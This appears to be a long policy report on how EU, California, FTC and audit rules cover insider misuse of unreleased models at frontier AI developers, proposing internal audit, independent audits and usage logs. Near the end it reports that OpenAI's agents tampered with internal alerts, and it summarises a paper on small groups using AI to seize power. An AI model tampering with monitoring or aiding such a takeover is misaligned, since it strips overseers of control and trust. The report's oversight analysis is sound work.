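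The Code's chapter on safety and security assigns responsibility more clearly than any of the other rules. A signatory must decide who manages systemic risk day to day, who supports and monitors those people, who oversees the whole process, and who checks that it works. The board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, must oversee the process and receive the results of the checks. Either an internal audit team or an outside firm can do the checking. The signatory must also give all these people enough money, staff and information.

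The Code requires signatories to plan for threats from their own staff as well as from outside hackers. To protect unreleased weights, it calls for background checks on people who could gain access to them, training in how to recognize and report insider threats, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A developer must report a serious security breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California requires a report only if someone has been.

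These measures would make it harder for the researcher to steal the model, but they would do less to reveal what she used it for, since she has permission to use it.

Outside evaluators must normally test a model before its release in the EU. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The evaluators examine how the model behaves rather than auditing the developer.

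OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the internal controls discussed here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta, a listed company, therefore accepted fewer voluntary controls than OpenAI and Anthropic, which are private.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

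The act applies less clearly to a model that never leaves the company. The act's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market. Its introductory text exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about whether those duties apply to a model that only staff can use.

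### What developers have published about internal use

Several developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and they revise these documents often. The table compares one 2025 version from each of the five companies.

| Developer | Document | Main provisions on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Covers significant agents used only internally; requires safeguards against misbehaving models in large-scale internal use once certain capabilities are high |
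| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Covers sabotage by models and loss of control, as well as weapons and cyberattacks |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Aims to protect weights from theft; plans to publish how much of its code its own models write |
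| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Limits access to a core research team, or a few experts, if a model reaches high or critical risk |

Meta's approach restricts people most directly, since it reduces the number who can use a dangerous model. But it applies only once Meta has judged the model dangerous. OpenAI and Google concentrate on what a model might do on its own inside the company. This is a reasonable priority after the Hugging Face break-in, but their approaches mostly don't address the human user.

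Anthropic has published the most about the monitoring it actually does, including automatic checks on how its staff use Claude Code. In May 2025 it revised its security standard to no longer cover theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Those employees are the best placed to steal the weights. Defending against them is difficult and expensive, so Anthropic may just be more honest about this limit than companies that have said nothing.

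These documents contain little about an employee who has permission to use a working model but uses it for a forbidden purpose. The laws require more only if the result could be catastrophic.

### Enforcement so far, and the threat of federal override

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February. The group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misbehavior that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act independently for long periods.

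The dispute shows that a framework's wording matters a great deal. The developer writes the promise and interprets it first, so an ambiguous promise can benefit it more than a weak one. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in avoids this problem by relying on older, more general laws.

The federal government may override the state laws before they are tested. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but Congress could, and members of both houses have drafted bills to do so.

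The House draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, appeared on 4 June 2026 and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require audits of frontier developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law.

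A federal law could require stronger or weaker internal controls than the state laws it replaced. Audits twice a year in every state would be a clear improvement on one a year in Illinois, if they also covered internal use. But a law that suspended the state rules without replacing the Illinois audit would remove the only US requirement that an outsider assess a frontier developer's safety controls. Illinois lawmakers tried to guard against a weaker substitute by letting developers comply with their act through a federal law only if that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

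AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to specify the design of a logging system in a statute, but a weaker reason not to require some record of who uses an unreleased model, since such a record would still be needed as models changed.

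## Which privacy and security rules require outside audits of private developers?

Rules that protect personal data come closest to requiring an audit of access controls and logs at a private developer. California will require yearly cybersecurity audits of large companies that handle many residents' data, including OpenAI, although a company may use its own employee as the auditor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required outside assessments of some companies it accused of misleading users, including Meta and Twitter. Developers that sell to US agencies also accept outside assessments of the systems they sell.

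None of these rules depends on a stock listing. But each set protects particular data or systems, so they would mostly not apply to the researcher who ran an unreleased model in the evenings for her brother's business.

### California's cybersecurity audits

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) enforces the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Its audit rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*. They rely on thresholds in the privacy law, for which Wyrick Robbins' *California’s New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* gives the current figures. A business needs an audit if it meets either of these tests:

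- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.
- It has yearly revenue above $26,625,000 and, in the previous year, handled the personal information of at least 250,000 Californians or households, or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 Californians.

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about 490 times the threshold, and ChatGPT almost certainly has more than 250,000 users in California. A company with revenue above $100 million in 2026 must complete its first audit report, covering all of 2027, by 1 April 2028. OpenAI's first cybersecurity audit is therefore due about a month after Anthropic's first assessment of its financial controls. Companies with revenue between $50 million and $100 million have until 2029, and smaller ones until 2030.

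CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require the auditor to be a "qualified, objective, independent professional" but let that person work for the company. An internal auditor may not help build or run the security program under review. The chief auditor must report to an executive who sets the auditor's pay and is not directly responsible for that program. This stops the head of security from choosing a friendly auditor, but the internal auditor still works for management, whereas a listed company's financial auditor comes from outside and answers to independent directors.

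In other ways, the rules borrow heavily from financial auditing. They list the PCAOB, which regulates listed companies' auditors, under a slightly incorrect name among the bodies whose standards an auditor could use. The company must hand over any relevant information the auditor requests. Findings must rest mainly on evidence such as documents, tests and interviews, not on managers' assurances.

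The auditor works from a list of 18 parts of a security program and assesses those that apply. One is access control, which includes limiting each employee to the personal information their job requires and ending that access when they leave. Another is the central storage, retention and monitoring of logs. The list also covers software that can "monitor the activity of authorized users", which is especially relevant to insiders.

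If the auditor found that nobody monitored the logs and that this put personal information at greater risk, the report would have to describe the gap in detail and include the company's plan and timetable for dealing with it. That is more demanding than the SEC's Item 106, which a company can satisfy by describing whatever processes it has.

By 1 April each year, an executive must certify to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor. An executive could truthfully sign this certificate even if the audit found serious weaknesses, whereas SOX certificates cover the controls themselves. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Understanding California Cyber Audit Requirements* (2026) suggests that the executive could be personally liable for inaccuracies, especially deliberate ones.

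The audit report goes to the executive who runs the security program. The company does not have to publish it, give it to the board or routinely file it with the agency. The agency can also audit companies itself, with or without warning, and can subpoena a company that refuses to cooperate. Fines are roughly $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the agency counted a great many violations.

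### What the California audits leave out

Because the audits protect personal information, they cover some kinds of model misuse much better than others. Suppose an OpenAI engineer used an unreleased model to search customers' ChatGPT conversations for messages from an ex-partner. The audit should examine the controls meant to prevent this and check whether the engineer needed access to those conversations and whether anyone monitored the logs.

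The researcher's software for her brother didn't involve anyone's personal information, so her project would fall outside the audit. The audit might still cover the computers she used, because the rules include any system that "can provide access to personal information". If customers' conversations were stored on the same machines, the auditor could check who logged in to them. The login records would show that she had used a system she was allowed to use, but probably not what she asked the model to do.

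The same regulations may also add some work for a developer that wants to monitor its staff. A company must assess the privacy risks before it uses automated processing to infer an employee's reliability or behavior from systematic observation. A developer would probably need such an assessment before having software scan its usage log for suspicious activity by employees, since California's privacy law protects employees too. California therefore regulates the review of a usage log more clearly than it requires anyone to keep one. The assessment requirement is unlikely to prevent monitoring, because the company can weigh the benefit of catching misuse against the loss of privacy.

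### Meta's 2020 order

The FTC's privacy orders rest on consumer protection law, so they can bind private companies as well as listed ones, often for 20 years.

Facebook, now Meta, accepted such an order in 2012. In 2019 the government accused it of breaking the order by misrepresenting users' control over their data and what it shared with outsiders, and by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) then replaced the 2012 terms with stricter ones that closely resemble SOX.

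| SOX, for a listed company's finances | Meta's order, for users' data |
|---|---|
| An independent audit committee | An independent privacy committee that meets at least four times a year |
| The chief executive and chief financial officer certify each periodic report | The chief executive and compliance officers certify the privacy program every quarter and compliance with the whole order every year |
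| Management assesses ICFR every year | The company assesses privacy risks and tests its safeguards every year |
| An outside auditor gives a yearly opinion on ICFR | An outside assessor reviews the privacy program every two years |

In some respects the order is stricter than SOX. Meta chooses the assessor, but the FTC can reject its choice. The assessor must give the FTC its working documents on request and cannot withhold any as confidential or legally privileged. Meta must keep for five years documents that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance, so a manager could not throw away a memo about a weakness.

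The order also protects the committee from Meta's controlling shareholder. Removing a member for good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 61%, too few to do so alone. At SpaceX, nothing comparable appears to stop Elon Musk from replacing directors on the audit committee.

A false certificate exposes its signer to civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC's announcement of the settlement. But as under SOX, the certificate depends on what the signer knows. Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, summaries of privacy reviews and incidents, and sub-certifications from staff who run the program.

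The order requires Meta to let only employees with a business need access stored user data. That limit would bar a Meta engineer from feeding users' private messages to an unreleased model out of curiosity, but not from using the same model to write a relative's business software.

Meta's order remains in force until at least April 2040, but the company has spent years fighting an attempt to tighten it. In 2023 the FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from minors' data and to expand limits on facial recognition (KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says*). In January 2025 the agency concluded that it could modify the order (FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*). In May 2025 an appeals court held that the trial court had kept jurisdiction over enforcement of the settlement (Mealey's *D.C. Circuit*, 2025).

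The argument continued in November 2026, when Meta's lawyer told the trial judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). A 20-year order gives users lasting protection, but this dispute suggests the FTC could struggle to update such an order as AI changes.

### Twitter's order now binds a SpaceX company

Twitter has remained under FTC orders through several changes of ownership. It was still private in 2011, when it accepted an order requiring a security program and an outside assessment every two years. It went public in 2013. In 2022 the FTC accused it of targeting ads using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order, which also requires it to limit employees' access to users' data.

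Musk took Twitter private that October and later renamed it X. xAI bought X's parent in March 2025, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). SpaceX then bought xAI, so it now owns X Corp., the company bound by the order. X Corp.'s obligations under the order run until 2042, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

The order probably does not bind xAI's model developers directly. FTC orders usually cover the named company, its successors and the businesses it controls, but not its parent or sister companies. The order still matters to xAI because Grok trains on US users' posts by default (Tech Times, *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order*, 2026). X Corp. would have to consider the order when sharing users' data with the rest of the group.

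On 15 May 2026, X Corp. (2026) petitioned the FTC to set aside or modify the order. It called the failures behind the 2011 case the "growing pains of a young technology company" and argued that Musk's leadership has brought a "total transformation". It also argued that the current order obstructs its AI work. Budington (2026) replied in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape its privacy duties by changing its name.

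As X argues, two decades is a long time to hold a company accountable for the conduct of people who may have left. But new leadership is not evidence of better controls, and SpaceX said in its June filing that its AI business, which includes X, was still putting its controls in place.

Twelve states, led by Iowa, support the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Three senators urged the FTC in July to reject it (MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order*, 2026). Federal law gives the agency 120 days to answer such a petition. That period ended in mid-September, but no ruling appears to have been reported. Unless the FTC has granted the petition, the order still applies.

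### Assessors have missed violations

Outside assessments did not prevent the violations that led to either company's current order. PwC assessed Facebook under the 2012 order and concluded that its privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of its users through an app. The government later accused Facebook of failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program, which Facebook had hired PwC to assess. No regulator seems to have formally blamed PwC.

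Twitter misused phone numbers and email addresses from 2013 to 2019, while the 2011 order required an assessment every two years. The public learned of the misuse because Twitter disclosed it. The assessors may not have been careless, since their job was to examine a security program and the misuse was in advertising. Even a competent assessor can miss misconduct in a part of the company that the assessment does not cover.

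To make assessments more thorough, Meta's 2020 order requires the assessor to identify specific evidence for each finding and bars it from relying mainly on management's statements. These requirements may have helped, because the FTC reported in 2023 that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program.

OpenAI does not appear to be under an FTC order of this kind, though the agency's October demand for documents on safety incidents could eventually lead to one. Such an order could cover more than personal data, because the FTC's authority covers deception in general. For example, if OpenAI had misled customers about how closely it monitored its models, a settlement could require an outside assessor to check that monitoring.

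### Government contracts

US agencies generally require the cloud services they use to pass a security assessment under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An accredited outside firm usually tests the service against a list of controls, including those for access and log review. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program covers contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. It accepts a self-assessment for some contracts and requires an outside one for others. A developer can also sell its models through an already approved cloud provider, such as Microsoft or Amazon, which takes on part of the compliance work.

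These assessments cover only the contracted system. If OpenAI ran a separate version of ChatGPT for federal agencies, the assessor would want to know which OpenAI employees could administer it and what the logs recorded. The researcher's unreleased model would normally run on other computers, which the assessor would have no reason to examine.

### How the three compare

| | California's audit | FTC orders | Government contracts |
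|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large businesses with many Californians' data | Companies under an order, such as Meta and X Corp. | Companies that sell covered services to US agencies |
| Scope | Security of personal information | Mainly users' data and promises about it | The contracted system |
| Auditor | An independent professional, who may be an employee | An outside assessor | Often an accredited outside firm |
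| Who reads the report | The executive in charge of security | The FTC and, at Meta, the board's privacy committee | The government agency |
| Main penalty | Fines for each violation; perjury for a false certificate | Civil penalties, such as Meta's $5 billion | Loss of the contract; triple damages for fraud |

Meta's order is the strongest of these arrangements because the assessor comes from outside the company and both independent directors and a regulator read the results. But a company comes under such an order only after the FTC has accused it of wrongdoing. California's audit requirement applies to OpenAI without any accusation, though OpenAI can use its own staff as auditors and keep the report within management.

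California lets a company reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose if the audit meets all the state's requirements. A developer that already pays an outside firm to assess its government service could therefore have the same firm do its California audit. The developer could also ask the firm to check who uses its unreleased models and why, but none of these rules generally requires that.

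## Would public-company controls, extended to private developers, catch insider misuse?

Applying public-company controls to a private developer such as OpenAI would probably expose more false accounting but very little misuse of models. Even at listed companies, auditors often approve financial controls that later turn out to have failed. Some proposals written for AI developers would catch more misuse because they would have someone check how staff use unreleased models.

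The last column of the table applies each proposal to the researcher's evening project for her brother's business.

| Proposal | What someone would check | Who would check it | Who would read the result | Would it reveal her project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOX duties for large private companies | The accounts and the controls behind them | Management and an outside auditor | The public | Very unlikely |
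| Internal audit | Risk management, including access to models | Staff who report to the board | The board | Possibly, if there is a usage log to sample |
| Independent safety audit | Safety and security across the company | Outside specialists | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary | Unlikely in the near term |
| Logging of internal use | Who used which model, when and for what | Reviewers outside the user's team | Security staff, and directors if an executive is involved | Probably |

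### What studies of SOX have found

The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) measured changes in audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption from auditor attestation between 2020 and 2022. The median increase was $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies, and auditors do not bill separately for attestation, so the figure only approximates its cost.

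Companies also spend money internally on documenting and testing controls: about $1.8 million a year at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, according to a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti that GAO cites. OpenAI could easily afford that. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation also has indirect costs, which may arise whatever a company's size. Engineers at an AI developer, for example, might put off improving a billing system because they would have to document and test its controls again.

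The benefits are harder to measure. GAO examined 100 restatements, in which companies correct published accounts. Of the 56 companies exempt from attestation, 73% reported both ineffective ICFR and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the 44 that were not exempt. But exempt companies tend to be smaller and younger, which could explain the gap. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 support that explanation. Small exempt companies made material restatements at a rate of 2.5% a year, slightly below the 2.7% for mid-sized companies that needed attestation. The rate was 1.5% for the largest companies and 4% for emerging growth companies, which are exempt and generally young.

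Research on weaknesses that managers miss provides stronger evidence for attestation. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) studied audit records from 76 companies in the first two years of Section 404. Auditors, rather than the companies, had found about three-quarters of the unfixed control flaws, and companies tended to underrate the flaws they found themselves. Managers have had two decades of practice since then, so the auditors' share may be lower now.

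Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated what small companies gained and lost from their exemption between 2007 and 2014. The companies saved about $388 million in audit fees, but weaknesses they failed to disclose and fix lowered their later earnings by about $719 million. Nobody can directly count undisclosed weaknesses, so the researchers inferred them from the characteristics of companies that did report problems.

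Auditors also miss many problems. Radu and Zanella (2023), whose results GAO summarizes, studied companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had warned of ineffective controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favorable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem became public. The sample leaves out any misstatements that attestation prevented, so it is little help in estimating the total value of attestation. But the results suggest that a favorable opinion is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

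All these studies concern errors or fraud in company accounts. They do not test whether SOX makes employees less likely to misuse a company's technology.

### FTX and Macy's

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how bad controls can get at a private company. Investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022, and it filed for bankruptcy that November. John J. Ray III, who took over as chief executive and had managed the liquidation of Enron, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls." FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Management used a shared email account to reach the keys to cryptocurrency holdings, so a login record could not have shown who had used it.

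The central fraud at FTX depended on software that let Alameda Research run up a negative balance that would have got other customers cut off. Alameda, a trading firm owned mostly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, spent billions of dollars of customers' money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

Some SOX duties would have done little good at FTX, because its executives could have signed false certifications and assessed their own controls as effective. An outside auditor's opinion on ICFR would have been more useful, because the auditor would have had to test the controls over customers' deposits and ask who could change the code. But that would have required a competent auditor, and the SEC later accused Prager Metis, one of the outside firms FTX hired to audit its financial statements, of failing to understand the risk that Alameda posed. The firm settled without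 admitting or denying the charge.

FTX is the strongest argument for extending the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) to large private companies, since the fraud left a shortfall of about $8 billion in its accounts. A researcher's unauthorized project would be harder to detect in a developer's accounts because it would only slightly increase the computing bill.

At Macy's, the US department store chain, attestation did not prevent a much simpler deception. In late 2024 the company revealed that one employee had hidden about $151 million in delivery costs over nearly three years with false accounting entries. During that time, management and the outside auditor, KPMG, reported that ICFR was effective. After the discovery, Macy's disclosed a material weakness.

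The Macy's employee falsified the kind of record that ICFR is meant to protect, and attested controls missed it for nearly three years. A developer should therefore not count on such controls to reveal model misuse that never affects the accounts.

### Reporting duties based on size

The law professors Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson argued in 2013 that the number of shareholders of record is a poor test of whether a company should have the duties of a public company. They saw those duties as a way to hold large, powerful companies accountable to society as well as to protect investors. That reasoning would cover OpenAI however few shareholders of record it has.

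Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, suggested a narrower change in October 2021. She wanted the SEC to reconsider how it counts record holders, so that pooled investment vehicles could no longer hide how many people really own a company. The invented AI developer described earlier has 360 holders who count toward the limit of 2,000. If the SEC counted the 5,000 clients behind the developer's 20 pooled vehicles instead of the vehicles themselves, the total would be 5,340. The SEC could make this change by rewriting its own definition, but it could not count employees who received shares as pay, because Congress excluded them.

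A company could avoid a test based on its number of investors by selling shares only to large institutions. OpenAI's main funding round this year had only 25 investors. The SEC would also have to decide how far to count the shareholders of each investor, since some investors, such as SoftBank, have many. A test based on revenue or assets would be harder to avoid. Britain already requires large private companies to publish audited accounts, but it doesn't require an auditor's opinion on their internal control over financial reporting.

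The SEC instead plans to narrow attestation, a change that CFA Institute's *Investors Should Be Watching More Than Just the SEC’s Proposal* (2026) calls harder to justify for exceptionally large companies. Critics wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins on 30 October 2026, urging him to withdraw that plan and others. They argued that companies stay private because of too few rules in private markets rather than too many in public ones. As evidence, they cited the growth of offerings under Regulation D, which contains the most common exemptions for private sales of securities. These offerings raised $588 billion in 2009 and nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025.

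Those totals overstate how much money reaches companies such as OpenAI, because they include money that investment funds raise for themselves. The argument still fits OpenAI fairly well, because the company could not have stayed private at its present size without enormous private funding, so stricter rules for private markets might push it to go public sooner.

The objection that publishing a private company's finances would help its competitors is weaker for OpenAI now that Anthropic, its closest rival, has to publish its own.

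The larger problem is that if OpenAI had to file the reports, the public would learn almost nothing about how staff use unreleased models, though it would learn much more about the company's debts and computing costs.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that auditors could tell directors when a developer's risk management isn't working. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, so a colleague who noticed the researcher's evening jobs could go to them without telling her manager.

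Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues (2018) examined how audits of computer systems help identify employees who break security policies. Most evidence of this kind is weakened by the possibility that well-run companies may be more likely to have good internal auditors in the first place.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that internal auditors at an AI developer could test models, review how the board oversees risk, and audit the computer systems around the models. The systems audit would include checking who has access to unreleased models, whether logs capture the relevant activity, and whether monitoring works in practice.

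At the researcher's company, the auditors would quickly discover that there was no usage log and could report this to the board. If the company then created one, the auditors could sample it. If 600 people had access to the model and the auditors reviewed the work of 60, chosen at random, they would have a one in ten chance of picking the researcher. They could improve their chances by concentrating on unusual patterns, such as long sessions every evening.

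Gomez and colleagues expect that ordinary IT auditors could do much of the work on access and logging, whereas testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires scarce AI specialists. An auditor can compare a log with a list of approved projects without knowing how to train a model, but might need a researcher's help to judge whether a strange request was part of an experiment.

A company can also show its internal auditors sensitive material that it would hesitate to show outsiders, but each additional person with access could leak it. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, or having them examine the most sensitive material in a controlled room for a limited time.

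Schuett acknowledges that internal audit would slow a developer down and that its value depends on the people who do it. He also warns that senior managers can capture it. For example, an auditor who wants a promotion may hesitate to investigate the chief executive. A board can reduce this risk by choosing the head of the audit team and setting that person's pay itself, but only if the directors are willing to hear bad news.

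### Independent audits of safety and security

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal auditors are too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. It recommends that independent specialists examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, including its internal use of models. An audit of only the best-known product could be accurate about that product and still miss a riskier model that the company uses internally.

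They propose four levels of audit. Higher levels take less of what the company says on trust. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between written policy and actual practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
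| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring system |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

A level 1 audit would be unlikely to catch the researcher, because the auditors would largely accept the company's word if it said that staff used unreleased models only for work. At level 2, they would interview staff and examine internal records, so they might well discover that nobody kept a log. At level 3, they could examine any system and continuously monitor the company's use of computing, but they could easily overlook $40,000 of computing at a company that spends billions.

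Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. For now, independent audits are therefore more likely to find a missing control than to identify the person who exploited it.

Cost would not be much of an obstacle for OpenAI, but finding enough qualified auditors might be. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in particular subjects, such as computer security or biological weapons. Their proposal would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under review and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs, because many experts own shares in the companies they might audit.

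Developers have good reasons to protect model weights and research plans, but companies already show secrets to outsiders when they negotiate a merger. Typically, a small team examines the documents under strict confidentiality rules and takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Auditors of AI developers could work in a similar way, at the developer's offices and on devices the developer controls, and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details.

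Audits can also turn into box-ticking. If auditors only checked whether a company had a logging policy, the company could pass with a log that nobody read. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and widen an inquiry when they found something odd. That freedom makes companies' results harder to compare, so Brundage and colleagues also want common standards and a body like the PCAOB to check the auditors' work.

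The hardest objection to answer is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Illinois will forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a developer in the hope of being rehired the next year. From level 3 upward, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. One possibility is a fund that all developers pay into and a regulator controls.

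Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such audits. This is a reason for some caution about their case, although the independence rules they propose would also restrict their own organizations.

### A log of internal use

The risk of larger-scale misuse than the researcher's is a separate reason to log internal use. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do those people's work, the plotters would need far fewer people. The paper's proposed safeguards include monitoring how people inside a developer use its most capable models.

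A log that could expose a plot of this kind would also expose much smaller misuse. It would record who used which model and when, and enough of each request to show its purpose. Software could flag unusual entries for a reviewer outside the user's team. Six weeks of requests about a small business's software would look quite different from requests about AI research, so a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the researcher's project within days.

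Staff at a large developer may make millions of requests a week, far too many for people to read. But automated review is already practical, since Anthropic uses it to check how its staff use Claude Code. AI agents complicate review because they make many requests on an employee's behalf, so the log of requests would have to link every agent to the person responsible for it. OpenAI's agents tampered with internal alerts, so the company would also have to keep the log where agents could not tamper with it.

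A complete log would contain much of the company's most valuable research, making it attractive to thieves. Reviewers could see only names, times and project codes at first, and open the text of a request if something looked wrong. This would also give employees some privacy. They might still dislike being watched, and some might avoid legitimate but unusual experiments for fear of having to explain them.

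Logging works least well against the people Davidson and his coauthors worry about most. A researcher usually can't switch off the log, but a chief executive may be able to order someone else to do it, or dismiss the head of security for asking questions. The company could make this harder by sending a copy of the log to people the chief executive doesn't control, such as a committee of independent directors with its own technical staff. They would need to investigate gaps in the log as well as suspicious entries. Alameda's special privilege was in FTX's code for years, but nobody independent of Bankman-Fried had the job of looking for it.
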